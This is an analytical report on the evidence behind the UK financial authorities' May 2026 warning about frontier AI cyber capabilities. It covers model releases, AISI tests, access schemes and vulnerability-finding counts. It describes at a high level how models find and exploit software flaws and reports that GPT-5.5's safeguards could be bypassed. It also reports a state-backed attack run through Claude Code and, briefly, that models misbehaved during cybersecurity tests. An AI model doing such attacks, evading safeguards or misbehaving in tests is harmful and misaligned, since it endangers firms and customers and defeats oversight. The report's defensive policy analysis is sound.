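# The AI cyber capability evidence behind the UK financial authorities' May 2026 warning

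## What the UK authorities said in May 2026

On 15 May 2026, HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can hold a conversation, write software, operate other programs and work through long tasks with little help. The authorities wrote that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at "significantly higher speed, greater scale, and lower cost".

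That sentence makes four claims, about skill, speed, scale and cost, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Skill is whether a model can solve problems that defeat a competent professional, which could be tested by giving people and models the same graded problems. Speed is how long the model takes to do a task. Scale is how much it can take on at once, such as how many programs it can search for flaws in the time a professional takes to read one. Cost is what a result costs in computing compared with wages, and it has to include failed attempts.

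Of the four, skill matters most. Automated scanners have for decades checked thousands of machines for known flaws faster and more cheaply than any person could, but nobody considers them better hackers than professionals. The new claim was that AI with a scanner's speed and reach had also surpassed professionals in skill. The authorities stated this in the present tense and without hedging. They attached a condition only to the consequences, saying in the next sentence that the capabilities amplify threats to firms, customers and financial stability "if used maliciously".

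### What "cyber capabilities" covers

The phrase covers several kinds of work that differ a good deal in difficulty. Suppose a bank's website runs on a program that accepts messages from outside, and the programmer forgot to limit their length. An overlong message can overwrite neighbouring memory and corrupt what the program does next. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone breach security. Finding it might involve reading the code or sending the program odd messages until it crashes.

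A crash is a nuisance, but it does not let an attacker in. To get in, the attacker has to write a message so precise that the program carries out the attacker's commands instead of crashing. Code or a sequence of actions that does this is called an exploit. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, because the corrupted memory is harmless or another protection in the computer blocks the attempt.

A working exploit gives the attacker control of only a single web server, which probably holds nothing worth stealing. The attacker must still collect passwords, move from machine to machine, gain wider permissions, stay unnoticed, and finally reach the payment system or the customer records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, makes the same distinction in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on a model from the American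 company Anthropic. AISI explained that even its expert-level hacking puzzles test skills only in isolation. A real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and parts of a network, and takes human experts many hours, days or weeks.

Defenders fix a vulnerability with a patch, a software change that removes it. The supplier writes the patch. The bank then has to test it, because a bad patch can take a service down, and install it on every affected machine. The flaw stays open until that is done. So a model that finds flaws adds to defenders' work even if it is never used in an attack.

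A model could therefore surpass a skilled practitioner at finding flaws, match one at writing exploits and fall short at carrying an attack through to the end. The authorities' headline sentence does not distinguish between these abilities, but they were more specific further down. They wrote that frontier models can quickly find weak points throughout a firm's systems, possibly in large numbers, and "enable exploitation" of them. This statement is easier to defend than the headline sentence. It covers finding flaws and helping someone exploit them, but does not extend to a model breaking into a bank and completing the attack by itself.

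### Who issued the statement, and to whom

In a letter of 9 July to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), gives the fullest account of how the official roles fit together. The Treasury leads within government on the financial sector's resilience, meaning the sector's ability to keep working through disruption. The Bank supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and oversees financial market infrastructure, the payment, clearing and settlement systems on which financial firms depend. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the whole financial system. The FCA regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and it supervises many smaller firms that the PRA does not.

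On whether a model can out-hack a professional, the three signatories were most likely passing on a judgement based on other people's measurements, because measuring what AI models can do is not their job. AISI had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026, according to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. In July Bailey described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority for cyber security, according to *Bank of England*, a parliamentary answer Emma Reynolds (2025) gave as a Treasury minister. Broadly, AISI tracks how fast the models improve so that government can prepare, and the NCSC turns what is known into advice for businesses. Bailey wrote that the Bank receives threat intelligence and technical expertise from the NCSC and draws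 on AISI's guidance.

The authorities addressed the warning to regulated firms and financial market infrastructure. Bailey described the audience as banks, insurers and market infrastructure. In *Busy Week for AI* (2026), the law firm Cooley read it more broadly, as all regulated firms. The wording supports that reading, since the FCA also regulates payment companies, brokers and advisers. Reuters' *UK firms should take steps to limit risks from frontier AI models* (2026), published the same afternoon, went further still and opened by telling British companies in general to act.

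A firm cannot breach the statement itself. The authorities explained in a footnote that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations" and that it brought together and reinforced existing messages. The rules behind it are those on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running, or restore them, during disruption. In the main text, however, the authorities used firmer language. They wrote that firms "need to take action" and listed steps in five areas, from the board's understanding of the risk to recovery after an attack.

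Lawyers advising financial firms gave more weight to the statement's firmness than to its disclaimer. Baker McKenzie told clients that the statement clearly signalled how the FCA would apply its existing rules, and that firms should expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more demanding threat. Later official references support that reading. A member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing about AI-related cyber risks, citing International Monetary Fund warnings that these could threaten the whole system. In his reply of 4 June, *Financial Services*, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore (2026) cited the joint statement as part of the government's response. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) shows that the FPC then endorsed the statement as a set of practical steps within the existing framework. In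 November the PRA, the FCA and the Bank issued a set of practices on AI and the shrinking time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. These were also non-binding, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

### What the statement leaves out

The authorities gave little evidence in the text for such a large claim. They did not name a model, give any test results, prices or counts of flaws, or define a skilled practitioner. A reader cannot tell whether the comparison is with a competent tester a few years into the job or one of the best in the world, or whether it is with one person or a team.

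The financial authorities could have used AISI's scale, which sorts its hacking puzzles into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes expert-level work as typically requiring more than ten years of experience. If the authorities meant "practitioner" in AISI's sense, their claim was weaker than saying that AI had surpassed experts. However, the statement does not link its wording to AISI's levels, and "skilled" is not one of them.

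Two law firms filled the gap with different readings, both narrower than the authorities' sentence. Baker McKenzie wrote that frontier models "may already exceed" skilled humans in speed, scale and cost, which adds a hedge the authorities had not used and omits their separate claim about skill. In *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, written for DAC Beachcroft, Jonathan Hopkins (2026) kept the claim about skill but limited it to "certain cyber-related tasks" and to the comparison with individual practitioners. Hopkins's reading is easier to support with tests of the kind AISI runs.

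The further reading that the authorities recommended does not identify the basis for the sentence about practitioners either. The version of the statement on the Bank of England's site, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026), lists NCSC guidance on preparing for a wave of patches, on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI, and on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. The authorities also recommended a webinar held the day before by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), where UK financial firms and authorities prepare for disruption. They offered all of this to help firms decide what to do, and did not present any of it as evidence for that sentence.

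The only trace of a citation is in a copy of the FCA's text that Neopay, a payments consultancy, published on its site as *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models*. In that copy, the words "Link is external" appear directly after "cyber capabilities" and again after the mention of the CMORG webinar. The tag looks like a label copied from the FCA's web page, which implies that "cyber capabilities" once linked to a page outside the FCA's site. The address does not appear in the reprint or in the wording of the FCA's or the Bank's version, so the link's target cannot be established.

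The tag may refer to AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, or to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which seems to have appeared shortly before the statement and covers both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the day of the statement, the regulatory news service MLex, in *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026), set the warning beside UK testing of the same two models. But the reporter made that connection, and an NCSC page or a developer's own report would fit the tag just as well. Either AISI page would support only the sentence's claim about skill. Both measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take a human, but neither reports how long the model itself took or what a run cost, so the claims about speed and cost would still have no source.

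### The governor's letter as a key to the evidence

Bailey's July letter, a reply to questions sent on 25 June by the Treasury Committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, is the best written guide to the Bank's thinking. The committee published it on 14 July as *Correspondence from Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026). Bailey named the models, writing that Anthropic's Mythos was the first to show this level of cyber capability and that GPT-5.5 had since also demonstrated a "step change". A footnote on GPT-5.5 cites AISI's April 2026 evaluation. Bailey singled out the length and complexity of the software tasks that the models could now complete, because the abilities these tasks require (writing code, using tools, recovering from errors) are closely linked to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

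Bailey also wrote that the Bank and the PRA had been focused on the subject since the release of Mythos, and that the three authorities had jointly agreed to issue the statement. They were therefore very likely thinking of Mythos in May. There is some independent support for this from Reuters, which noted on the day of the statement that Bailey had spoken in April of major cybersecurity risks from Mythos.

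However, Bailey wrote the letter eight weeks after the statement, in answer to different questions. He set out the Bank's assessment as of July, after the FPC had met and worked through its own scenarios, and he did not give a specific source for the sentence about skilled practitioners. Some of his evidence postdates the statement. He took the number of flaws Mythos Preview had found from an Anthropic count dated 22 May, a week after the statement came out. The Bank also drew on confidential supervisory information about individual firms, which the public cannot examine. The letter covers only the Bank's assessment, and the Treasury and the FCA may have relied on other evidence.

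The letter's wording is more cautious as well. Bailey, the Bank's governor, did not repeat the comparison with a skilled practitioner. The May text presents higher speed, greater scale and lower cost as current facts, whereas he wrote that frontier AI "may materially change" the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He also listed several limits on what the tests prove, including that the models can be costly to use at scale. It is unclear from the two documents alone whether the Bank's view had softened by July or the May sentence had compressed a more careful view. Mythos Preview and AISI's April evaluation of GPT-5.5 existed when the authorities published, so officials could have relied on them. Anthropic's count of 22 May came later and can only help to test the warning in hindsight.

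## The models released in early 2026 and who could use them

Anthropic and OpenAI together released six frontier models between early February and the end of April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that Bailey named in July, came at the end of this series. Both companies publish system cards, long documents that describe how they tested a model, what safeguards they added, and how dangerous they think the model could be if a hacker used it.

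### Six models in three months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the general public in the first week of February. It charged developers $5 for every million tokens the model read and $25 for every million it wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic gave the model no cyber rating because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, set no formal threshold for hacking ability at any level. It released Opus 4.6 under protections called "AI Safety Level 3", but that label is not a measure of hacking ability.

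Two months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 system card that the model had saturated all of the company's cyber tests. These tests were Anthropic's main measure of hacking ability, and they could no longer track progress. Staff had also seen signs of abilities that they had expected only in later models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gives that rating if the model removes existing bottlenecks to expanding cyber operations. A model could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

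OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. It used three groups of tests, and held that doing well on all of them was necessary for a High rating but did not prove that a model deserved one. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass every threshold, so the company could no longer rule High out. OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks did not yet represent a hardened target, with defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints that Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on.

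GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) again applied the High rating, this time to a general-purpose model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*, it was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with a built-in ability to operate a computer. Its hacking results were mixed. It completed 11 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, but it solved five of the 11 scenarios in Irregular's set. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini, added later in March, fell below High.

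Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February and announced the model on 7 April, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is the closest statement in the developers' announcements to the authorities' sentence about skilled practitioners, though Anthropic was describing its own product.

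Even so, Mythos Preview had no formal cyber rating. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment under its policy covered chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' wishes, and the automation of research, but not hacking. According to a footnote, the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were both out by the end of April, when AISI published test results for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed at roughly the same level, well ahead of Opus 4.7, which was close to GPT-5.4. Anthropic had said it would try out new safeguards on an "upcoming Claude Opus model" because that model would carry less risk than Mythos Preview. The model it meant was probably Opus 4.7.

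The companies' ratings are a poor guide to which model was better at hacking. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High and Mythos Preview had no rating, yet AISI found Mythos Preview clearly stronger. A High rating also does not mean that a model is better than a professional, because OpenAI defines High by what an attacker could automate, not by comparison with human skill.

### How better programming became better hacking

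Developers promoted most of these models for strengths other than cyber capability. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 planned more carefully, kept working for longer and caught more of its own mistakes in code, all of which also help hackers.

When asked why a program crashes on a long message, a model reads the code, guesses at the cause, runs the program to check, looks at the error, revises its guess and eventually writes a fix. Hunting for a vulnerability takes nearly all the same steps but ends with an exploit instead of a fix. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic that worked much like this. The testers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read, experiment and report. The model used Claude Code, an ordinary programming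 tool.

Long attacks also require reliability. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ends the attempt, it will complete a 30-step attack about 21% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 74%. A model that notices a failed step and tries another way will succeed more often. Some models can summarise their earlier work when they reach the limit on how much text they can process at once, which lets them continue tasks that would once have been too long.

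OpenAI's results for GPT-5.3-Codex fit this account. On professional-level hacking puzzles, where the model had a dozen tries at each, it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On the simulated network attacks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. One of the newly completed scenarios involved an unreliable connection to the target. OpenAI said the route was fairly simple but took a lot of trial, error and waiting to follow. The scoring was generous, because one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass.

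OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", so its cyber skills may not have come from general improvement alone. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these skills, which had emerged from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic made the same point about Claude Opus 5 in July, and AISI took a similar view after testing GPT-5.5.

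Outsiders cannot easily check such statements, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out some security training, since a company that trains a model on huge amounts of programming work will almost certainly include some security flaws for it to fix. But if Anthropic and AISI are broadly right, any company that builds a much better programming model will also get a better hacking model, even if it doesn't intend to. OpenAI had noticed the same tendency by December 2025, when it wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* that general progress was also bringing jumps in more specialised abilities.

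### Who could use the models

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The 11 named partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the device maker Apple, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. None of the named partners was British, and only one was a bank. Most UK financial firms stood to benefit indirectly, when partners found and fixed flaws in the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that the firms use.

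Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Opus 4.6. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity.

To watch for misuse, Anthropic relied on probes, detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes. It had developed six to detect hacking when it released Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the company was adding the ability to block malicious traffic and accepted that this would hinder some legitimate security research. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent uses, such as building a computer worm; those with some innocent uses, such as writing exploits; and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for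 vulnerabilities. It did not block any of them, because it had already vetted the users. For powerful models on general release, it planned to block all requests of the first kind and most exploit-writing.

Anthropic said it held the model back because it was too useful to attackers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) describes the model's skill at turning vulnerabilities into complete attacks as a primary reason for the limited release. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The two explanations are compatible, since the system card attributes the decision "largely" to cyber capabilities, which leaves room for other reasons.

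OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was for people whose security work kept triggering its safeguards. Ordinary customers could use OpenAI's models without joining it, whereas Glasswing determined who could use the model at all. When OpenAI's scheme began as a pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, logged-in users had access to the model's advanced hacking abilities by default, subject to monitoring. Those who often made risky requests had to verify their identity to keep that access. OpenAI's systems could also reroute requests flagged as suspicious to the weaker GPT-5.2.

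The company stopped this downgrading with GPT-5.4 in March. Instead, it began blocking individual messages from customers outside Trusted Access on some services, mainly those where it did not keep customers' data and so could not investigate afterwards. On 14 April it announced a larger version of the scheme. According to the security company Penligent, the new arrangement would let some defenders meet fewer refusals from existing models, while a smaller group of vetted users could request a more permissive model.

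GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT and to software developers within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. Because the model was widely available, preventing misuse depended on its safeguards. AISI found that these could be bypassed, and OpenAI updated them several times in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

### Why a second developer mattered

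For a few weeks in April, Anthropic's choice of partners determined who could use the most capable hacking model that AISI had tested. An attacker would have had to get access through one of those partners or steal the model. Anthropic's restrictions gave less protection once OpenAI put a comparable model on general sale, because an attacker could then open an account and try to get past the safeguards.

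Before GPT-5.5 was released, the government had already concluded that AI's effect on cyber security was "not isolated to a single company". The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote this on 15 April in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They took OpenAI's expansion of Trusted Access, announced the previous night, as a sign of it. This was weak evidence, since a company can widen an access scheme without having a model as strong as its rival's. AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 about two weeks later gave the conclusion proper support before the joint statement came out.

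Bailey was a little more reassuring in July, writing that access to such models was restricted to trusted partners "at least in their most powerful forms". GPT-5.5 was on general sale by then, so he presumably meant Mythos and versions of OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions. He added that safeguards on widely available models are not universally reliable.

Anthropic's approach has since moved closer to OpenAI's. On 6 October it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. It said it would move the Glasswing members into one of these tiers. The program covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and future models.

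### How far behind open-weight models were

Access schemes work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, where nobody is monitoring them. The developer cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts open-weight models' lag behind closed models at four to seven months. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed model that had performed about as well. The lag is the time between the open-weight model's release and the closed model's.

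Most of the evidence comes from 70 narrow cyber tasks, each a self-contained test of one hacking skill. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The seven-month figure comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must chain many steps. On these ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, falling short of a closed model that was weaker than Opus 4.5 and seven months older than V4-Pro.

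AISI was less confident in the cyber-range comparison than in the task comparison, because it has fewer ranges than tasks and because a model that stalls on a range may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. The comparison at expert level also rests on little evidence, since only eight of the 70 tasks are that hard. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

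They were also cheap to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress of the three, but an attacker may accept that if they can afford dozens of failed runs.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, open-weight models would catch up with them between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this prediction because its results covered closed models released up to February, and it could not tell whether open-weight developers would repeat the much larger jumps of April.

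The authorities could not have used the July estimate in May, but AISI had been making similar measurements privately. It had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By the July estimate, DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in about April, was at about the level of a closed model from the previous November. So when the joint statement came out, the abilities the authorities described as current were very likely not yet available in a model that anyone could download.

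### What attackers had actually done

By mid-May 2026 there was already good evidence that hackers would use AI in serious attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The campaign showed that the group was willing to hand most of an attack to AI and that safeguards had not stopped it. But it took place before any of the six models came out, so it could not show what Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would do for an attacker.

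The official warnings did not include that evidence either. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals and that this was "now shifting". They cited AISI's tests to support the claim and mentioned no attack. The joint statement a month later described malicious use only as a possibility.

Bailey gave the Bank's view in July, writing that the newest models seemed so far to have been used "primarily" for good, to find and fix vulnerabilities. He also cited evidence that they still struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. The Bank has access to NCSC intelligence, which gives his assessment some weight. However, "primarily" allows for exceptions, and successful attackers have good reason to hide which tools they used.

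The models could also cause harm without a malicious user. In a system card of 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models' own misbehaviour would cause catastrophic harm, from very low to low. It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

### The American restriction of June 2026

The US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare. The models became available again on 1 July.

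British users suddenly lost service because of a block that no UK authority had ordered. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, reported for MLex that the block came as a surprise and disrupted access to frontier models including Mythos. She wrote that the Bank and the FCA had since sharpened their warnings and were questioning whether existing frameworks were enough to manage growing cyber risks and increasingly autonomous systems.

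The block exposed a weakness in the advice to use AI for defence, because a bank that relied on an American model to find its own vulnerabilities could lose access to it overnight, while attackers could still download open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which came out the same month. Bailey did not mention the block directly in his letter of 9 July, but he accepted that some restriction on the most capable models was an important part of managing the risk. He also encouraged firms to use the latest models they could get and called for more progress on international cooperation.

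## Software flaws the models found

New flaws found in real software are better evidence of a model's skill than most test scores, because a model may have seen the answer to a hacking puzzle during training but cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. By 15 May, Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser. The larger numbers reported are harder to interpret, because "vulnerabilities found" could mean anything from a suspected flaw that no person had checked to one with a working exploit.

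### How a model searches for flaws

For years the main automated way to find software flaws was fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs to see if it crashes. Fuzzers cost little to run, but they test some parts of a program much more thoroughly than others. Expert researchers read the code and reason about it, which is slow but finds much of what fuzzers miss. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early attempts to use older models such as GPT-4 for this work. The attempts showed some promise but produced too many false alarms to be practical.

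The newer systems let a model check whether a suspected flaw is real. Engineers put the model in a harness, software that gives it instructions, tools and a safe place to run the program. At Anthropic, the model first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that handles data from the internet would rate higher than one that only lists fixed values. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, tested for suspected flaws by running the program, and reported any they found with the steps needed to reproduce them. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important, and filtered out those that would affect almost nobody.

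Errors in how a program uses memory are the easiest to confirm, because an automatic tool can detect them when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. Logic errors are harder to confirm. If a login page admits the wrong person, the program doesn't crash, so someone has to decide whether it is doing what its designers intended. The near-perfect accuracy on memory errors therefore does not extend to every kind of flaw.

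### From a finding to a patch

By May, Anthropic had hired six outside security firms to check the findings. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity from low to critical, and writes a report. Anthropic or the firm then sends the report privately to the software's maintainers, who look after the code and are often volunteers. The maintainers make their own judgement and, if they agree, write and release a patch. Many also publish an advisory with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.

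By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, warned other security engineers that Anthropic used "disclosed" in its flaw counts to mean reported to maintainers, not made public.

The delay protects users, but it meant that outsiders could check very little in April and May. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing hashes, short digital fingerprints of reports it was keeping secret. When it releases a report, anyone can confirm that the report matches its fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a fingerprint proves only that a file existed, not that the file describes a real flaw.

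### What Anthropic reported before and in April

AI was finding serious flaws well before Mythos Preview. By early March, Anthropic had reported more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, described how Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. The Firefox security team reported in Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) that it had then found dozens more.

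Another company, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, had been searching open-source software since mid-2025. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE said it had reported 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and five in curl, a tool for transferring data.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers. The company said that many were critical and that every major operating system and web browser was affected. The model had also found weaknesses in encryption libraries, web applications and the software that separates customers from one another in cloud data centres. Some of the affected programs were closed-source, so the model had to reconstruct plausible source code from the finished program.

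Contractors had reviewed only 198 of the reports behind the "thousands" figure. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of those reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this pattern held, they had over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones still to report. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

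Anthropic described a few in detail, and they differ a good deal in what an attacker could do with them:

| Software | Age of the flaw | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | An attacker could crash a machine remotely |
| FFmpeg, a library for processing video | 16 years | A crash; Anthropic thought a working exploit would be difficult |
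| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Full control of certain file servers from anywhere on the internet; the model wrote a working exploit |
| An unnamed program that runs virtual machines | Not given | One customer's machine could corrupt the host's memory; the model could not write a working exploit |

The age of a flaw is a rough sign of how hard it was to find. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet fuzzers and human reviewers had missed its flaw since 2010. The FreeBSD flaw was simpler, and Carlini and colleagues took it as evidence for the value of scale, since a model can search every important file, including those people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

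These cases also provide some of the best public evidence for the authorities' claims about cost and speed. Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $20,000 is the fairer figure. It appears to cover computing but not the wages of the people who checked the results, and Anthropic gave no cost for the same search by human experts. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had produced exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. The testers were estimating, and nobody timed them on the same work.

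### From flaws to working exploits

The largest reported gain over earlier models was in writing exploits. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

Those 181 successes are attempts that worked, not different flaws. According to a footnote, the test left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, and the browser's other layered defences. The result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at this step, but weak evidence of how often it could take over a Firefox user's computer. Anthropic separately reported complete browser attacks that got through the sandbox, although its staff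 helped the model extend at least some of them and the details were still secret.

A broader test gave similar results. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, where the top step meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step at most, and only once. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten fully patched programs. That is a big jump, but it is far fewer than the 595 cases in which the model caused a less serious crash, on the bottom two steps.

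Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but layered defences again prevented it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did write exploits that would give full control of a machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to do so.

Anthropic also tested the model on flaws that were already public. Given a list of 100 known Linux flaws, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to write an exploit succeeded, and one of the more complex exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Such flaws are dangerous because a published patch shows attackers where the mistake was. If an attacker can go from patch to exploit in a day, an organisation that takes a month to install updates is at much greater risk than before.

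### How 23,019 candidates became 97 patches

On 22 May, a week after the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) published a dashboard of the open-source flaws it was handling. The top figure was 23,019 candidates, which includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw the model had produced, before any human review. In an accompanying update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave separate figures for findings the model itself had rated high or critical. The last column below comes from Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November (2026), which also covers other Claude models.

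| Stage | All severities, 22 May | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,900 | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | not given | 1,094 | not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 | 629 |

The biggest drop, from candidates to reviewed findings, happened because people had reviewed only 8% of the 23,019 candidates by 22 May. They confirmed 91% of those they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic had sent the findings rated most severe for review first, so people had checked only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 that the model rated medium or low.

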